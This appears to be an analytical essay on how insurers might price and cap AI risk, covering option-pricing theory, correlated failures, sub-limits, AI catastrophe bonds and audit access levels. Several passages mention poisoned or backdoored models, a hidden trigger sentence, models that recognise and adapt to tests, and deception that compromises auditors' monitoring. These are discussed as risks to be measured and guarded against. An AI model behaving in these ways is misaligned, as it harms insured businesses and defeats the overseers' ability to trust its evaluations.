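Suppose a policy pays $10 if an AI system fails during the year and nothing if it doesn't. No traded asset's price depends on whether the system fails, so an insurer must set aside the full $10 to be certain it can pay. A buyer can be certain of not losing money only by paying nothing. At any premium in between, both sides risk a loss. At $9 the insurer loses $1 if the system fails, and at $1 the buyer loses $1 if it doesn't. Arbitrage therefore rules out only premiums below $0 or above $10, and those limits are already clear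 from the policy's terms.

Even when the share is traded, the put may not have a single arbitrage-free price. Suppose the share in the earlier example could also end at $95, where the put pays $5. No combination of shares and cash matches the put in all three cases. The cheapest combination that always pays at least as much as the put still costs $6.67, and the most expensive one that never pays more costs $4. Any price between these two limits leaves no opportunity for arbitrage. *From Black-Scholes to Online Learning* (2014) calculates these upper and lower limits with linear programming and shows that they coincide when the share has only two possible moves.

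An insurer could look for a substitute, such as shares in the company that makes the model. Suppose the share price will go from $100 to either $120 or $90, and that it usually falls when the insured system fails. If there is any chance that the system will fail in a year when the share rises, the limits on the premium are still $0 and $10, because a hedge that is certain to work must cover that case too. If the share always fell when the system failed, the upper limit would drop to $6.67, the price of the put. In reality, a large AI company's shares will hardly react to improper refunds at one retailer.

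Option pricing already works for contracts that nobody trades, such as drilling rights, when they depend on something with a market price. The price of oil, for example, determines much of what a drilling right is worth. Duffie describes how the owner of an untraded option payoff can eliminate its risk by trading the share on which the payoff depends. He also remarks that companies sometimes apply these methods inappropriately. With AI cover, the loss itself has no market price, though tradeable AI risk bonds might one day supply something like one.

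### Jumps, updates and policyholders who change the risk

A market in AI losses would solve only part of the problem. The continuous hedge works because small price changes between adjustments cause only small losses. In an example from Black and Scholes, a trader buys one share at $15 and sells two options for $5 each, so the position is worth $5. If the share suddenly moves to $20 or $10, the position falls to $4.25. This loss grows roughly with the square of the move, so a $1 move would cost about 3 cents. Five $1 moves with an adjustment after each would cost about 15 cents, compared with 75 cents for a single $5 move, and the options' loss of value over time would help offset that loss.

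AI losses often come in jumps. When an agent wipes a customer database, a single command can take the loss from nothing to $1 million, leaving the insurer no chance to adjust its hedge in between. Black and Scholes address a milder problem, in which traders adjust their hedges only now and then, and argue that the remaining risk is small and can be diversified away. An AI insurer without a hedge keeps the whole risk, and diversification won't remove it if many clients use the same model.

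Volatility has to be stable, or at least visible when it changes. Options traders can enter a quoted option price into the formula and solve for the implied volatility, and later models allow that volatility to vary. But a provider's update can change a refund agent's losses overnight without affecting any quoted price. Historical data is a poor substitute for quoted prices, even in finance. Cohen and colleagues warn that there is usually only one record of past prices and that all of it may come from a calm period. A retailer's logs also record only one course of events.

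The buyer of an AI policy also controls the insured system, whereas the buyer of an option on a large company's shares can do little to move their price. Deposit guarantees share this weakness because the issuer chooses its own assets. With a capital buffer of 0.9%, raising asset volatility from 2% to 4% a quarter increases the guarantee's value from 0.43 cents to about 1.2 cents per dollar. An issuer that buys the guarantee at the lower price and then moves into riskier assets gains the difference at the guarantor's expense. A retailer that buys cover and then lets its AI agent approve larger refunds similarly gains at its insurer's expense.

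Merton sets the guarantee to expire at the next audit, which suggests a partial remedy. The guarantor can then charge for the new risk as soon as the audit reveals it. This gives an AI insurer another reason to sell short-term contracts, besides the decline in a system's performance.

### A failure rate is not a volatility

The σ in the formula is volatility, which describes how widely a price may spread around its expected path. An insurer can't substitute a measured failure rate, because that determines the expected loss, not the spread around it. A constant failure rate also produces four times as many failures over four years as over one, while a constant volatility only doubles the spread of returns, because that spread grows with the square root of time.

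Two agents with the same failure rate can have very different volatilities. If the refund agent's failure rate is 0.2% and its failures are independent, its yearly loss averages $60,000, with a standard deviation of about $3,000, or 5% of the average. If the failures instead arrive in independent batches of 100, perhaps because a trick spreads among customers, the average is still $60,000 but the standard deviation is about $30,000, or 50%.

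An insurer could measure the volatility of the losses directly and use that for σ, but it would then have to forecast how the losses will change, which option traders can avoid through replication. Suppose a company's AI losses are running at $100,000 a year with a volatility of 40%, and a policy covers next year's losses above that figure. If the insurer treats these losses like a traded share and assumes a zero interest rate, the formula gives a premium of about $15,900. If the insurer expects losses to grow by 22% over the year, the average payout is about $30,700.

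Expected growth drops out of the pricing formula for an option on a traded share because the hedge gains from that growth as much as the option does. Duffie gives a version of the formula that keeps expected growth and notes that it calculates the average discounted payoff, which is not generally the option's price. Without a hedge, an insurer has to estimate that average. This is ordinary actuarial work that assumes the logarithm of losses follows a normal distribution, though the calculation may look like Black–Scholes.

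### Replacing probabilities with limits

Some of the assumptions about the share can be relaxed. In *Robust option pricing*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Mansour (2016) derive limits on option prices without a probability model for the share. These limits hold even if the share price jumps and the market is incomplete. They depend only on the share's realised quadratic variation, which is the sum of its squared price changes over the life of the option.

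A single round of trading shows how limits on price moves can replace probabilities in pricing an option. Suppose a share at $100 can rise or fall by no more than 10%, and nobody knows how likely any move is. The seller of a put with a strike of $100 collects a $5 premium and shorts half a share for $50, leaving $55 in cash. This position is worth nothing if the share rises to $110 and $10 if it falls to $90, which is exactly what the put pays in each case. At every price in between, the position is worth at least as much as the put pays. A premium of $5 is therefore enough, whatever the probabilities. If the share falls past the limit to $80, the seller loses $5.

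*Minimax Option Pricing Meets Black-Scholes in the Limit* (Abernethy, Frongillo and Wibisono, 2012) turns this into a game of many rounds between an investor, who trades, and an adversary called Nature, who picks the worst price path the rules allow. The rules cap the variance of each price change, given the prices so far. If some trading strategy never ends up more than a certain amount short of the option's payoff, the option should cost no more than that amount. As the investor trades more often, the worst-case price approaches the Black–Scholes price. So the random walk that Black and Scholes assumed, which critics had often called too mild, is about the worst Nature can do under these rules.

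A cap on the variance of every small step rules out large jumps. In *How to Hedge an Option Against an Adversary*, Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues instead set a budget for the sum of the squared changes and separately limit the size of any single jump. With a budget of 0.04, Nature can make four moves of 10% or 400 moves of 1%. As trading becomes more frequent and the largest permitted jump shrinks, the price of a one-year put on a $100 share approaches $7.97, the same as in the Black–Scholes example with 20% volatility. The paper also gives the investor an explicit strategy, which is essentially the Black–Scholes hedge.

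However, the guarantee is weak at realistic jump sizes. For that put and a largest jump of 1%, the paper's general bound on the error is about $124, which is more than the put could ever pay. The true error may be far smaller, but an insurer could not use the theorem to show that.

More importantly, the investor still trades in every round. The setup resembles Shafer's testing by betting, which allows imaginary bets, except that here the bets have to bring in real money. The 2012 paper even assumes that the investor can trade arbitrarily large amounts. DeMarzo and colleagues stress that traders can hedge quadratic variation with existing securities as well as measure it. Without trading, the seller in the one-round example would need $10 to be safe instead of $5.

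Without trading, the robust approach therefore gives a worst case for AI cover, not a price. The worst case may still be useful if something limits it, as Chen's budget for an agent's risky actions is meant to do. If the reserves are accurate, a $500 budget limits the loss to $500, much as Nature's budget limits the share price. An insurer could safely charge $500, but a retailer has no reason to pay that much for at most $500 of cover.

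### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Economists' methods for pricing in incomplete markets all narrow the range of possible prices by assuming something that arbitrage doesn't provide. Suppose the policy pays $10 million if the AI system fails. Arbitrage allows any premium up to $10 million. If the insurer assumes a 2% chance of failure, the expected payout is $200,000, with a standard deviation of $1.4 million.

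One method, known as good-deal bounds, excludes prices that would be too attractive to last. The insurer might assume that competitors will step in if the expected profit exceeds half the standard deviation of the loss. The premium then cannot exceed the expected loss of $200,000 plus $700,000, or $900,000. This shrinks the range by 91%, but the new upper limit depends on both the assumed profit threshold and the assumed chance of failure. If the chance of failure is 4%, the limit is about $1.4 million.

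Another method, indifference pricing, looks for the premium at which the insurer is equally content to sell the policy or not. It needs a utility function, which is a rule for how much the insurer dislikes large losses. For one common type of function, the lowest acceptable premium in millions of dollars is

ln(1 − p + p × e^(10a)) / a

where p is the chance of failure and a measures the dislike of risk. With p at 2%, the premium is about $340,000 if a is 0.1 and about $1.08 million if a is 0.3. This method gives a single number, but different insurers will arrive at different numbers for the same policy. It also brings back the assumption about people's attitudes to risk that Black and Scholes had been able to drop.

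Both methods need the probability of failure and a charge for bearing risk, as an ordinary premium does. In Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's contract, for example, the capital charge covers the risk, while here the profit ceiling or the utility function determines that charge. An insurer gains some discipline from writing down its assumption about the charge, but it still needs tests or claims to estimate the probability of failure.

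No one seems to have published an AI premium derived by replication. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, one commentator reports having seen no public demonstration of even the less ambitious method underwriters want, which would use an observable AI signal to estimate the frequency and severity of losses, and then use those estimates to set a price. Option theory gives AI insurers an exact way to describe what a policy pays and a demanding standard for the assumptions behind its price, but not yet an established method of setting that price.

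## The case that shared and unprecedented failures can only be capped

An insurer that cannot estimate the probability of a loss can still cap what it will pay for it. In August 2026 Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), argued for treating the largest AI and cyber losses this way. It started from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

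Gen Re illustrates the distinction with two urns of 20 marbles, an idea it takes from Daniel Ellsberg. The first urn holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so a bet that pays $100 if the next marble is amber is worth $5. The second urn is made of frosted glass, and nobody can see how many of its marbles are amber, so nobody can calculate what the same bet is worth.

Gen Re then describes a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a premium of $15,000 and a limit of $2 million. Every year about 2% of the policyholders have an ordinary incident, such as a lost device or ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. From its own records, the insurer can expect to pay $50 million a year out of $150 million in premiums. But 4,000 of the policyholders also use the same AI coding assistant. If someone poisoned the underlying model so that it recommended code with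 a hidden backdoor, all 4,000 could claim at once. No insurer has a record of such an event, but this one can calculate a ceiling on its losses of $8 billion (4,000 × $2 million), or about 53 years of premiums.

Gen Re's claim that no probability attaches to such an event is too strong. An underwriter can always pick a number, and people do bet on frosted urns, whose contents they can't see. But little evidence would constrain the number. If the annual chance of a poisoned model is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $800,000, and if it is one in ten, $800 million. Experience won't narrow that range much soon. By the rule for failure-free tests, ten years without such an event would show only that its annual chance is below about 26%, and that assumes the models of the tenth year are like those of the first. An insurer may well have an opinion about the probability, but it would be reckless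 to stake the company on it.

### Why pooling fails

Shared failures would be a problem even if their probability were known, as the comparison with lawyers' claims showed. To see what they add to a premium, suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. Expected claims are $1 million whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the insurer has about a 0.34% chance of paying $5 million or more in a year. If all 100 customers use the same model and a single flaw harms either all of them or none, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $100 million.

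An insurer that wants enough money to pay every claim in 99.5% of years needs $4 million if failures are independent and $100 million if they are shared. If it charges 10% a year for the money it holds beyond expected claims, the premium per policy is $13,000 in the first case and $109,000 in the second. Few customers would pay $109,000 for a policy with an expected payout of $10,000.

Xu and colleagues, who price agents from their traces, represent this with a common shock. In most years each policy has its own ordinary losses. With probability q, a shock arrives and every policy switches to a different distribution of losses. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

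q × (1 − q) × (S − O)²

where S is the expected claim per policy in a shock year and O is the expected claim in an ordinary year. For the 100 policies that share a model, O is zero, S is $1 million and q is 1%. The standard deviation is then about $99,500 per policy, and it would be the same with 100,000 policies.

In Gen Re's example, O is $5,000. If a poisoned model led to 4,000 claims at the full limit, S would be $805,000. With q at 1%, the standard deviation of the year's total claims would be about $796 million. If the ordinary incidents were independent and each cost $250,000, the standard deviation from those incidents alone would be about $3.5 million.

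Because q × (1 − q) is at most a quarter, the standard deviation is at most half the gap between S and O. An insurer can therefore limit the variance by narrowing that gap, even without knowing q, the probability of a shock.

Insurers usually avoid correlated losses by spreading their policies over more regions or industries, but that does little to narrow this gap. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the reinsurance broker's warning that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across sectors and countries at the same time. A reinsurer can balance Florida hurricanes against Japanese earthquakes, but companies in Florida and Japan may use the same model. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this concentration the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover.

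### Writing the cap into the policy

The direct way to narrow the gap is a sub-limit, a lower limit on one kind of loss. If Gen Re's hypothetical insurer pays at most $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software supplier, the poisoned assistant costs it at most $400 million instead of $8 billion. The largest possible standard deviation falls from $4 billion to $200 million.

The cyber insurance industry already has model wording for capping losses from shared failures. It defines a widespread event as one that affects at least a stated number of outside computer systems (five in the model text) and applies a separate limit to all of a policyholder's losses from that event. Insurers can also exclude an event altogether. Lloyd's of London requires standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, and the clause must set out a robust basis for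 attributing an attack to a state.

Exclusions can do a lot of damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil. Once they lost access to insurance, they could not unload at most major ports, and Iran's exports plummeted. A sub-limit at least leaves customers with some cover.

Gen Re chose $100,000 with reinsurance in mind. Most cyber reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer receives a fixed share of the premiums and pays the same share of the losses. Many of these contracts cap the reinsurer's payments at about 300% of the premiums it receives. Suppose the reinsurer takes half the book, so it receives $75 million and pays at most $225 million. With the sub-limit, the poisoned assistant and the year's ordinary incidents cost $450 million, and the reinsurer's half exactly equals its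 $225 million cap. Without the sub-limit, the total is $8.05 billion. The reinsurer still pays $225 million, and the insurer must pay the other $7.8 billion.

Even this bound requires the insurer to know how many clients depend on each supplier. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude but cannot easily show what for. Questionnaires help, though the answers soon go out of date. If another 1,000 policyholders use the coding assistant through another product, the event costs $500 million, and the year's losses reach 367% of premiums. Gen Re's fallback assumes that all 10,000 policyholders are exposed, which gives a bound of $1 billion without any data on which clients depend on which supplier.

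Attribution looks like a bigger weakness. A backdoor might go unnoticed while different criminals exploit it at different companies over many months, and each break-in could look like an ordinary incident with a $2 million limit. If the insurer could trace only half of the 4,000 claims to the coding assistant, its maximum payout would be $4.2 billion instead of $400 million. The insurer can set the cap without estimating a probability, but to apply it, the insurer must prove a common cause and may have to get that proof from the policyholders' logs.

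A cap makes the missing probability matter much less, although it does not itself set a premium. Suppose underwriters' guesses about the annual chance of a poisoned assistant range from 0.1% to 2%. Without the sub-limit, expected claims from the event range from $8 million to $160 million, and the upper figure is more than all the premiums in the book. With the sub-limit, they range from $400,000 to $8 million. If the insurer holds the full $400 million in reserve at a cost of 10% a year, the total charge is between about $40 million and $48 million, nearly all of it the cost of capital. The 4,000 exposed policyholders would each pay roughly $10,000 to $12,000 for $100,000 of cover. An insurer could offer this cover at a reasonable price only if the same capital also backed unrelated risks.

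### Selling the tail to investors

Catastrophe bonds are attractive because bond investors have far more capital than insurers and reinsurers. Investors put money into a separate account, and it pays for the damage if a predefined disaster occurs. Otherwise, they get it back with interest well above the normal rate. Insurers have used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s. Many have a parametric trigger, a contract term that requires payment when a measurable event occurs, such as a wind speed above a stated level, without anyone assessing each loss.

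*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) propose extending the idea to AI.

| | AI risk bonds (Papyshev and colleagues) | AI catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Unpredictable behaviour of current systems | Extreme harm from the most advanced systems |
| Issuer | The organisation that builds or deploys the system | The developer, through a separate legal entity |
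| Trigger | Any bad outcome that the issuer defines before the sale | A measurable event, a court award, an industry-wide loss total, or a combination |
| Who sets the price | Investors, guided by auditors' ratings | Investors, with a surcharge based on an index of the developer's safety practices |

Papyshev and colleagues leave the trigger to the issuer because they think no regulator or scholar could list every way an AI system might misbehave. If investors find a trigger vague or too easy to set off, they will demand a higher return or refuse to buy. In the paper's model, the impact of an AI system follows a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and spread s, and investors lose everything if the impact falls to a threshold τ or below. They think the chance of this is

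P = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ) / s))

In a competitive market, the bond must be as attractive as a safe investment. Under the paper's assumptions about how investors dislike risk, this means

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−aR))

where r is what a safe dollar grows to, R is what a dollar in the bond grows to if nothing goes wrong, and a measures the dislike of risk. Suppose the safe return is 4%, a is 1, and the mean lies four spreads above the threshold. P is then 1.8%, and the bond has to return 7.4%. If investors think the spread is a quarter wider, P rises to 3.9% and the return to 11.7%. A developer that disclosed enough to convince investors that its system was more predictable could therefore borrow more cheaply, even if the system's average impact stayed the same.

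### Do investors know more than insurers?

That model describes how investors turn beliefs into a price, but does little to explain how they would form accurate beliefs. Papyshev and colleagues accept that even the developer does not know the true distribution of outcomes. Investors would rely on auditors, who would certify that the developer manages its risks well but could not foresee unpredictable outcomes, and an insurer could read the same audits.

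Reti and Weil's pricing has the same gap. They assume an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money per year and add four to six times that amount as compensation for risk, which gives a coupon, or annual payment, of 10–14%. The multiples are similar to those on past bonds for new or poorly modelled risks, but the 2% is their own estimate of a probability they describe as highly uncertain.

No one could infer the probability from the market price either. A 12% coupon is consistent with an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of five, or with an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of two. Reti and Weil suggest that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but buyers might also stay away because they distrusted the trigger. Prices would also be slow to correct. If investors priced a bond for a 2% annual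 chance of total loss and the true chance was 10%, there would still be a 35% chance of ten years without a loss.

Investors add money, but possibly less than the size of the market suggests. Reti and Weil concede that a disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also push down the price of AI shares, so investors would lose on both. Hurricanes don't usually have this effect. Some investors could offset the risk by betting against technology shares, but they would demand a higher coupon to cover the cost of the hedge.

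The numbers in the AI Frontiers essay are modest in any case. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover. By comparison, the severe scenario that Trout and colleagues describe has direct losses of around $100 billion, according to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The proposed bonds would cover at most 0.5% of that. (Like Trout and colleagues' lead author, Reti has a commercial interest in the subject: he runs a startup that focuses on measuring AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile.)

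The bonds also give up the main saving that insurance offers. Each bond holds all the money it might have to pay, so $100 million of cover requires $100 million of capital, whereas an insurer that pools many independent policies can provide the same cover with much less. Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that pooling works poorly for rare, severe failures anyway, and that with a bond, victims can be sure the money is there.

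### Triggers that miss the loss

A parametric trigger pays quickly because it doesn't measure the loss, but this also means the payout may not match the loss. Suppose a $100 million bond pays out if a model is unavailable for more than 24 hours. A poisoned model that stays online and costs its users $400 million would not trigger it. A 25-hour outage over a public holiday might cost users $10 million and still trigger the full $100 million payout.

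Such mismatches can affect a large share of payouts. For example, a bond might cover a serious loss that has a 2% annual chance, using a trigger that catches 60% of these losses and gives false alarms in 1% of other years. The bond would pay in about 2.2% of years. Investors can price that, but only 55% of the payouts would follow a serious loss, and 40% of serious losses would bring no payout.

The events that matter most for AI are also hard to define. Reti and Weil mention an AI that autonomously gains access to resources above some threshold. A reader commenting at AI Frontiers asked what it means for an AI to control resources, and what would happen if the money were in a human's name but the human was doing the AI's bidding. A trigger has to be a checkable property, such as wind speed, and many of the outcomes people fear from AI don't yet have one.

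Papyshev and colleagues define rogue behaviour as a documented deviation from a system's objectives or safety policies that leads to harm. This creates a further difficulty if the developer holds the evidence, because it may also be the one documenting the deviation. The developer would have a financial reason to report it, since the bond would pay the victims, but reporting could also damage its reputation.

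Reti and Weil see court awards as an accurate but slow basis for paying out the bond. They think an industry-wide loss total would avoid arguments over which company was to blame, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because the bond might pay out for a competitor's failure. They suggest combining triggers, so that a technical event moves the money into escrow and a court decision releases it. This should reduce payouts for harmless events, but the bond would still pay nothing for a loss that never set off the technical trigger.

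### Underwriting events that have not happened

All these contracts require someone to have thought of the event. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI presents a deeper problem than Knight's unknown probabilities, because analysts cannot even list the possible events. With Gen Re's frosted urn, they at least know that every marble is amber or blue. The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those known only to God, and it aims to move events from the third group into the second.

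In its procedure, an agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who does what, where and when. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent that can be made from cheap ingredients, then spreads it in 20 New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride. Underwriters who had no part in writing the account estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost, and update their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines and publishes the estimates, then writes another account.

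*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes an exercise for AI modelled on one the US Treasury runs each year for terrorism. In 2024, the Treasury described a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta and asked insurers what it would cost them. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year.

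This would probably give insurers much better estimates of severity, because they know what a week without a cloud provider costs, whether the cause is a bomb or a bad software update. It would help less with probability. Insurers estimate only losses for the Atlanta scenario, and such a specific event is a poor basis for estimating probability anyway. The chance of that bomb on that corner at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday is practically zero. Insurers need the chance of any similar attack, and adding up the probabilities of individual scenarios would count some events twice and leave out those nobody had imagined.

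One objection is that an AI disaster could be global, with one failure setting off others, and so be too large for this approach. The 2026 essay replies that the damage would often resemble damage insurers already understand, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. The terrorism insurance market did recover, but with federal help. Insurers pay a deductible based on their premiums, and once losses pass a certain threshold, the federal government pays most of the rest. It later recovers some or all of that money through surcharges on commercial policies. This precedent supports capping insurers' losses at least as much as it supports pricing extreme losses.

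### A government indemnity priced by experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover losses from AI disasters that private insurers could not cover, and charge developers for it. Developers would have to pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. The fee should reflect the developer's own risk. Operators of US nuclear plants also paid for a government indemnity, but their fee depended on the plant's maximum power output, so they could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

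The government would set the fee by estimating the damage from various disasters and asking experts, including the developers, how likely each one was. If the damage was $100 billion and the experts put the probability at 0.1%, the fee would be $100 million.

Experts may not bother to think hard, and developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In the usual version, if 30% of respondents put the annual chance of a disaster above 1% and the group had predicted 15%, those who gave that answer score ln(0.30 / 0.15), or 0.69, while the others score ln(0.70 / 0.85), or −0.19. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

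This works only if respondents expect most of the others to answer honestly. Trout would therefore make independent experts the large majority of respondents, and could exclude a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. Respondents could still collude, so Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. The few available studies of the scoring method agree with the theory, but Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

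A harder problem is that the method rewards honest answers, which may not be accurate. If 1,000 people sincerely guess how many marbles in the frosted urn are amber, the insurer learns what they think but still doesn't know the number. The survey is most useful when the experts have private knowledge, such as knowledge of a near miss in a laboratory. When they all lack evidence, the choice between a fee of $100 million and one of $1 billion reflects little more than the prevailing mood. Such a fee may still be better than none, which is what a developer pays if everyone agrees that the risk is impossible to price.

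### Who bears the rest

A cap on what an insurer pays does not limit the harm itself. If each of the 4,000 companies with the poisoned coding assistant lost $5 million, the total loss would be $20 billion. The insurer with the $100,000 sub-limit would pay $400 million, or 2%, and remain solvent. The companies would bear the other $19.6 billion, and if any went bankrupt, their unpaid losses would fall on their customers, employees and lenders.

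Leaving losses with policyholders limits moral hazard. LawAI considers moral hazard a real danger, though one that insurers can more than offset where firms already had too little reason to take care. But a company with $3 million in assets has no more to lose from a $500 million disaster than from a $3 million one, so a low sub-limit gives it little extra incentive to take care. A low sub-limit also gives the insurer little reason to demand precautions, as with the cancer classifier.

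A government backstop can compensate victims of a disaster that would ruin every insurer in the country, but Trout notes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. In that case the fee is in effect a tax that discourages dangerous training, and its value depends on whether developers respond by making their systems safer.

Limiting the harm itself requires restricting what an AI system can do, as Chen's budget for an agent's risky actions does. Xu and colleagues suggest that insurers should wait for narrower roles, explicit caps or public governance of the risk before covering agents that explore freely or set their own goals. Only narrower roles reduce the damage an agent can do, and the insurer would have to check that the agent stays within its role.

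## The case that outsiders need more than outputs

An insurer that covers an agent because its role is narrow still depends on how the agent will behave in new situations. Suppose the refund agent pays anyone whose message contains a particular odd sentence, perhaps because of something in its training data. If no customer has written that sentence, the flaw will not show up in a sample of 3,000 requests, or even in all 200,000. Once someone posts the sentence online, the insurer's measured failure rate no longer applies.

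Testers cannot find such a sentence by trying everything, because 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁸⁰ combinations. An auditor with white-box access can search more efficiently by following how small changes in a message alter the model's internal calculations. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether a behaviour its developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that white-box access therefore allows stronger attacks than black-box access. They also want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because a clean result means less when the auditor could only send messages.

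Others have since made similar arguments. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts that black-box tests are a valuable first assessment, but warns that models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers routinely withhold the material needed to check their safety claims, so the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible.

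### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues turn this view into a four-level scheme for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. The auditor takes less on trust at each successive level.

| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box access to several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
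| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, interviews and samples of logs, for months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models, for several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
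| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, continuously | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, the paper considered the first level achievable at once and the top two not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues mainly want to avoid an "abstraction error", in which auditors mistake a correct finding about one component for a finding about the whole. For example, auditors might test a company's flagship product while a riskier version runs elsewhere. The same model can also become riskier when someone gives it a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes its instructions. A company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief can run stolen weights without the product's safeguards.

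Even the cheapest of these audits would cost between four and nine times the refund agent's $66,700 premium. But if the insurer covered 1,000 businesses using the same model, one audit of the model's developer would cost $300–600 per policy. The insurer would learn little from that audit about each retailer's own instructions, tools and payment limits.

### Interpretation, safeguards and logs

People who ask for "more access" may want to interpret the model, inspect the safeguards around it, or obtain complete logs of its use. The assurance levels combine these requests, but each would change a different part of the refund agent's premium. The figures below are invented.

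Interpretation could help an insurer predict how a failure rate will change with new customers. Suppose researchers find a pattern of internal activity that appears in 30% of refund requests. The agent pays refunds outside the retailer's policy on 0.5% of requests with the pattern and 0.07% of the others, which gives the overall rate of 0.2%. If the pattern appears in 60% of requests at another retailer, the predicted rate there is 0.33%. At the same volume and cost per failure, expected claims rise from $60,000 to about $98,000. The insurer can calculate this before the second retailer has any results.

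But the researchers had to count failures to learn that the pattern mattered. If the pattern only reflected something visible in the messages, such as a customer describing hardship, the insurer could get the same prediction by reading the messages. White-box access makes the price more accurate only if the internal pattern predicts failures better than anything an outsider can observe.

Inspecting safeguards could change an insurer's estimate of rare, large losses. Suppose the insurer fears that a trick for getting undue refunds will spread among customers, and estimates a 5% chance each year of an outbreak costing $750,000. That adds $37,500 to expected annual claims. The insurer then examines the payment software and finds that it stops all refunds once a day's total reaches $100,000, until staff have found the cause. If this works, one outbreak can cost at most about $100,000, and the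 addition falls to $5,000. If the insurer holds the full cost of an outbreak in reserve at 10% a year, it saves another $65,000 annually. Nobody has to look inside the model, but the insurer should trigger the limit in a test, because the safeguard may be in the code but switched off. It also has to watch for slower frauds that never reach the limit.

Complete logs could correct the average. Suppose the retailer supplies records of only the 180,000 requests from its website, and a sample of them gives a failure rate of 0.2%. The insurer applies that rate to all 200,000 requests and expects claims of $60,000. But the agent also answered 20,000 requests by phone, where it failed 2% of the time. The year's failures were 360 on the website and 400 by phone, which cost $114,000 in total. An insurer that priced from the website records would have charged for little more than half of the expected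 loss.

Logs are output evidence, so this last example supports demanding all of the outputs, but nothing more. The retailer already holds its logs and controls its payment software, so both are far easier to obtain than the weights of another company's model.

### Interpretability as a discount

*Algorithmic Insurance* connects transparency to a premium directly. The idea is that people who understand a system's decisions can catch its errors before they become claims. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki write

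Premium with transparency = premium × [1 − ξ × g(ζ)]

where ζ is the level of transparency, from 0 for a black box to 1 for full transparency. The function g(ζ) also rises from 0 to 1, and ξ is the share of the tail risk that full transparency would remove.

The mammography study sets ξ at 0.5 and g(ζ) at ζ^1.5, and assumes that the cost of transparency rises with ζ³. For screening, the premium is about $1.34 million. The best level of ζ is 0.33, which lowers the premium by about $129,000 and costs roughly $64,000.

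These results depend on assumed values. If ξ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best level of transparency would save only about $5,000 in premium. The theory describes ζ as interpretability, but in the case study ζ is the share of scans that a radiologist also reads. A radiologist can read a scan without knowing how the classifier works. The study therefore estimates the value of a second reader and offers no evidence that explaining the classifier would make that reader better.

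The definition of ξ is also doubtful, because it ignores whether the human and the algorithm make the same mistakes, which affects how many errors a reviewer can catch. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki define ξ as the algorithm's tail risk divided by the human's. As the two risks approach each other, ξ approaches 1, so full transparency would remove nearly all of the tail risk. Suppose the classifier misses 10 cancers, and a radiologist working alone would miss 10% of cancers. If their errors are independent, the radiologist should catch 9 of the 10. If those 10 tumours are hard for anyone to see, the radiologist might catch 2.

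Reviewers also need time and skill. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human checking will become the scarce resource as AI gets cheaper, and that expertise will erode because automation removes the junior work through which people acquire it. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since both may miss the same errors. Their argument rests on an economic model, not on measurements of reviewers' performance, but it is a reason not to assume that a discount justified today will still be justified in five years.

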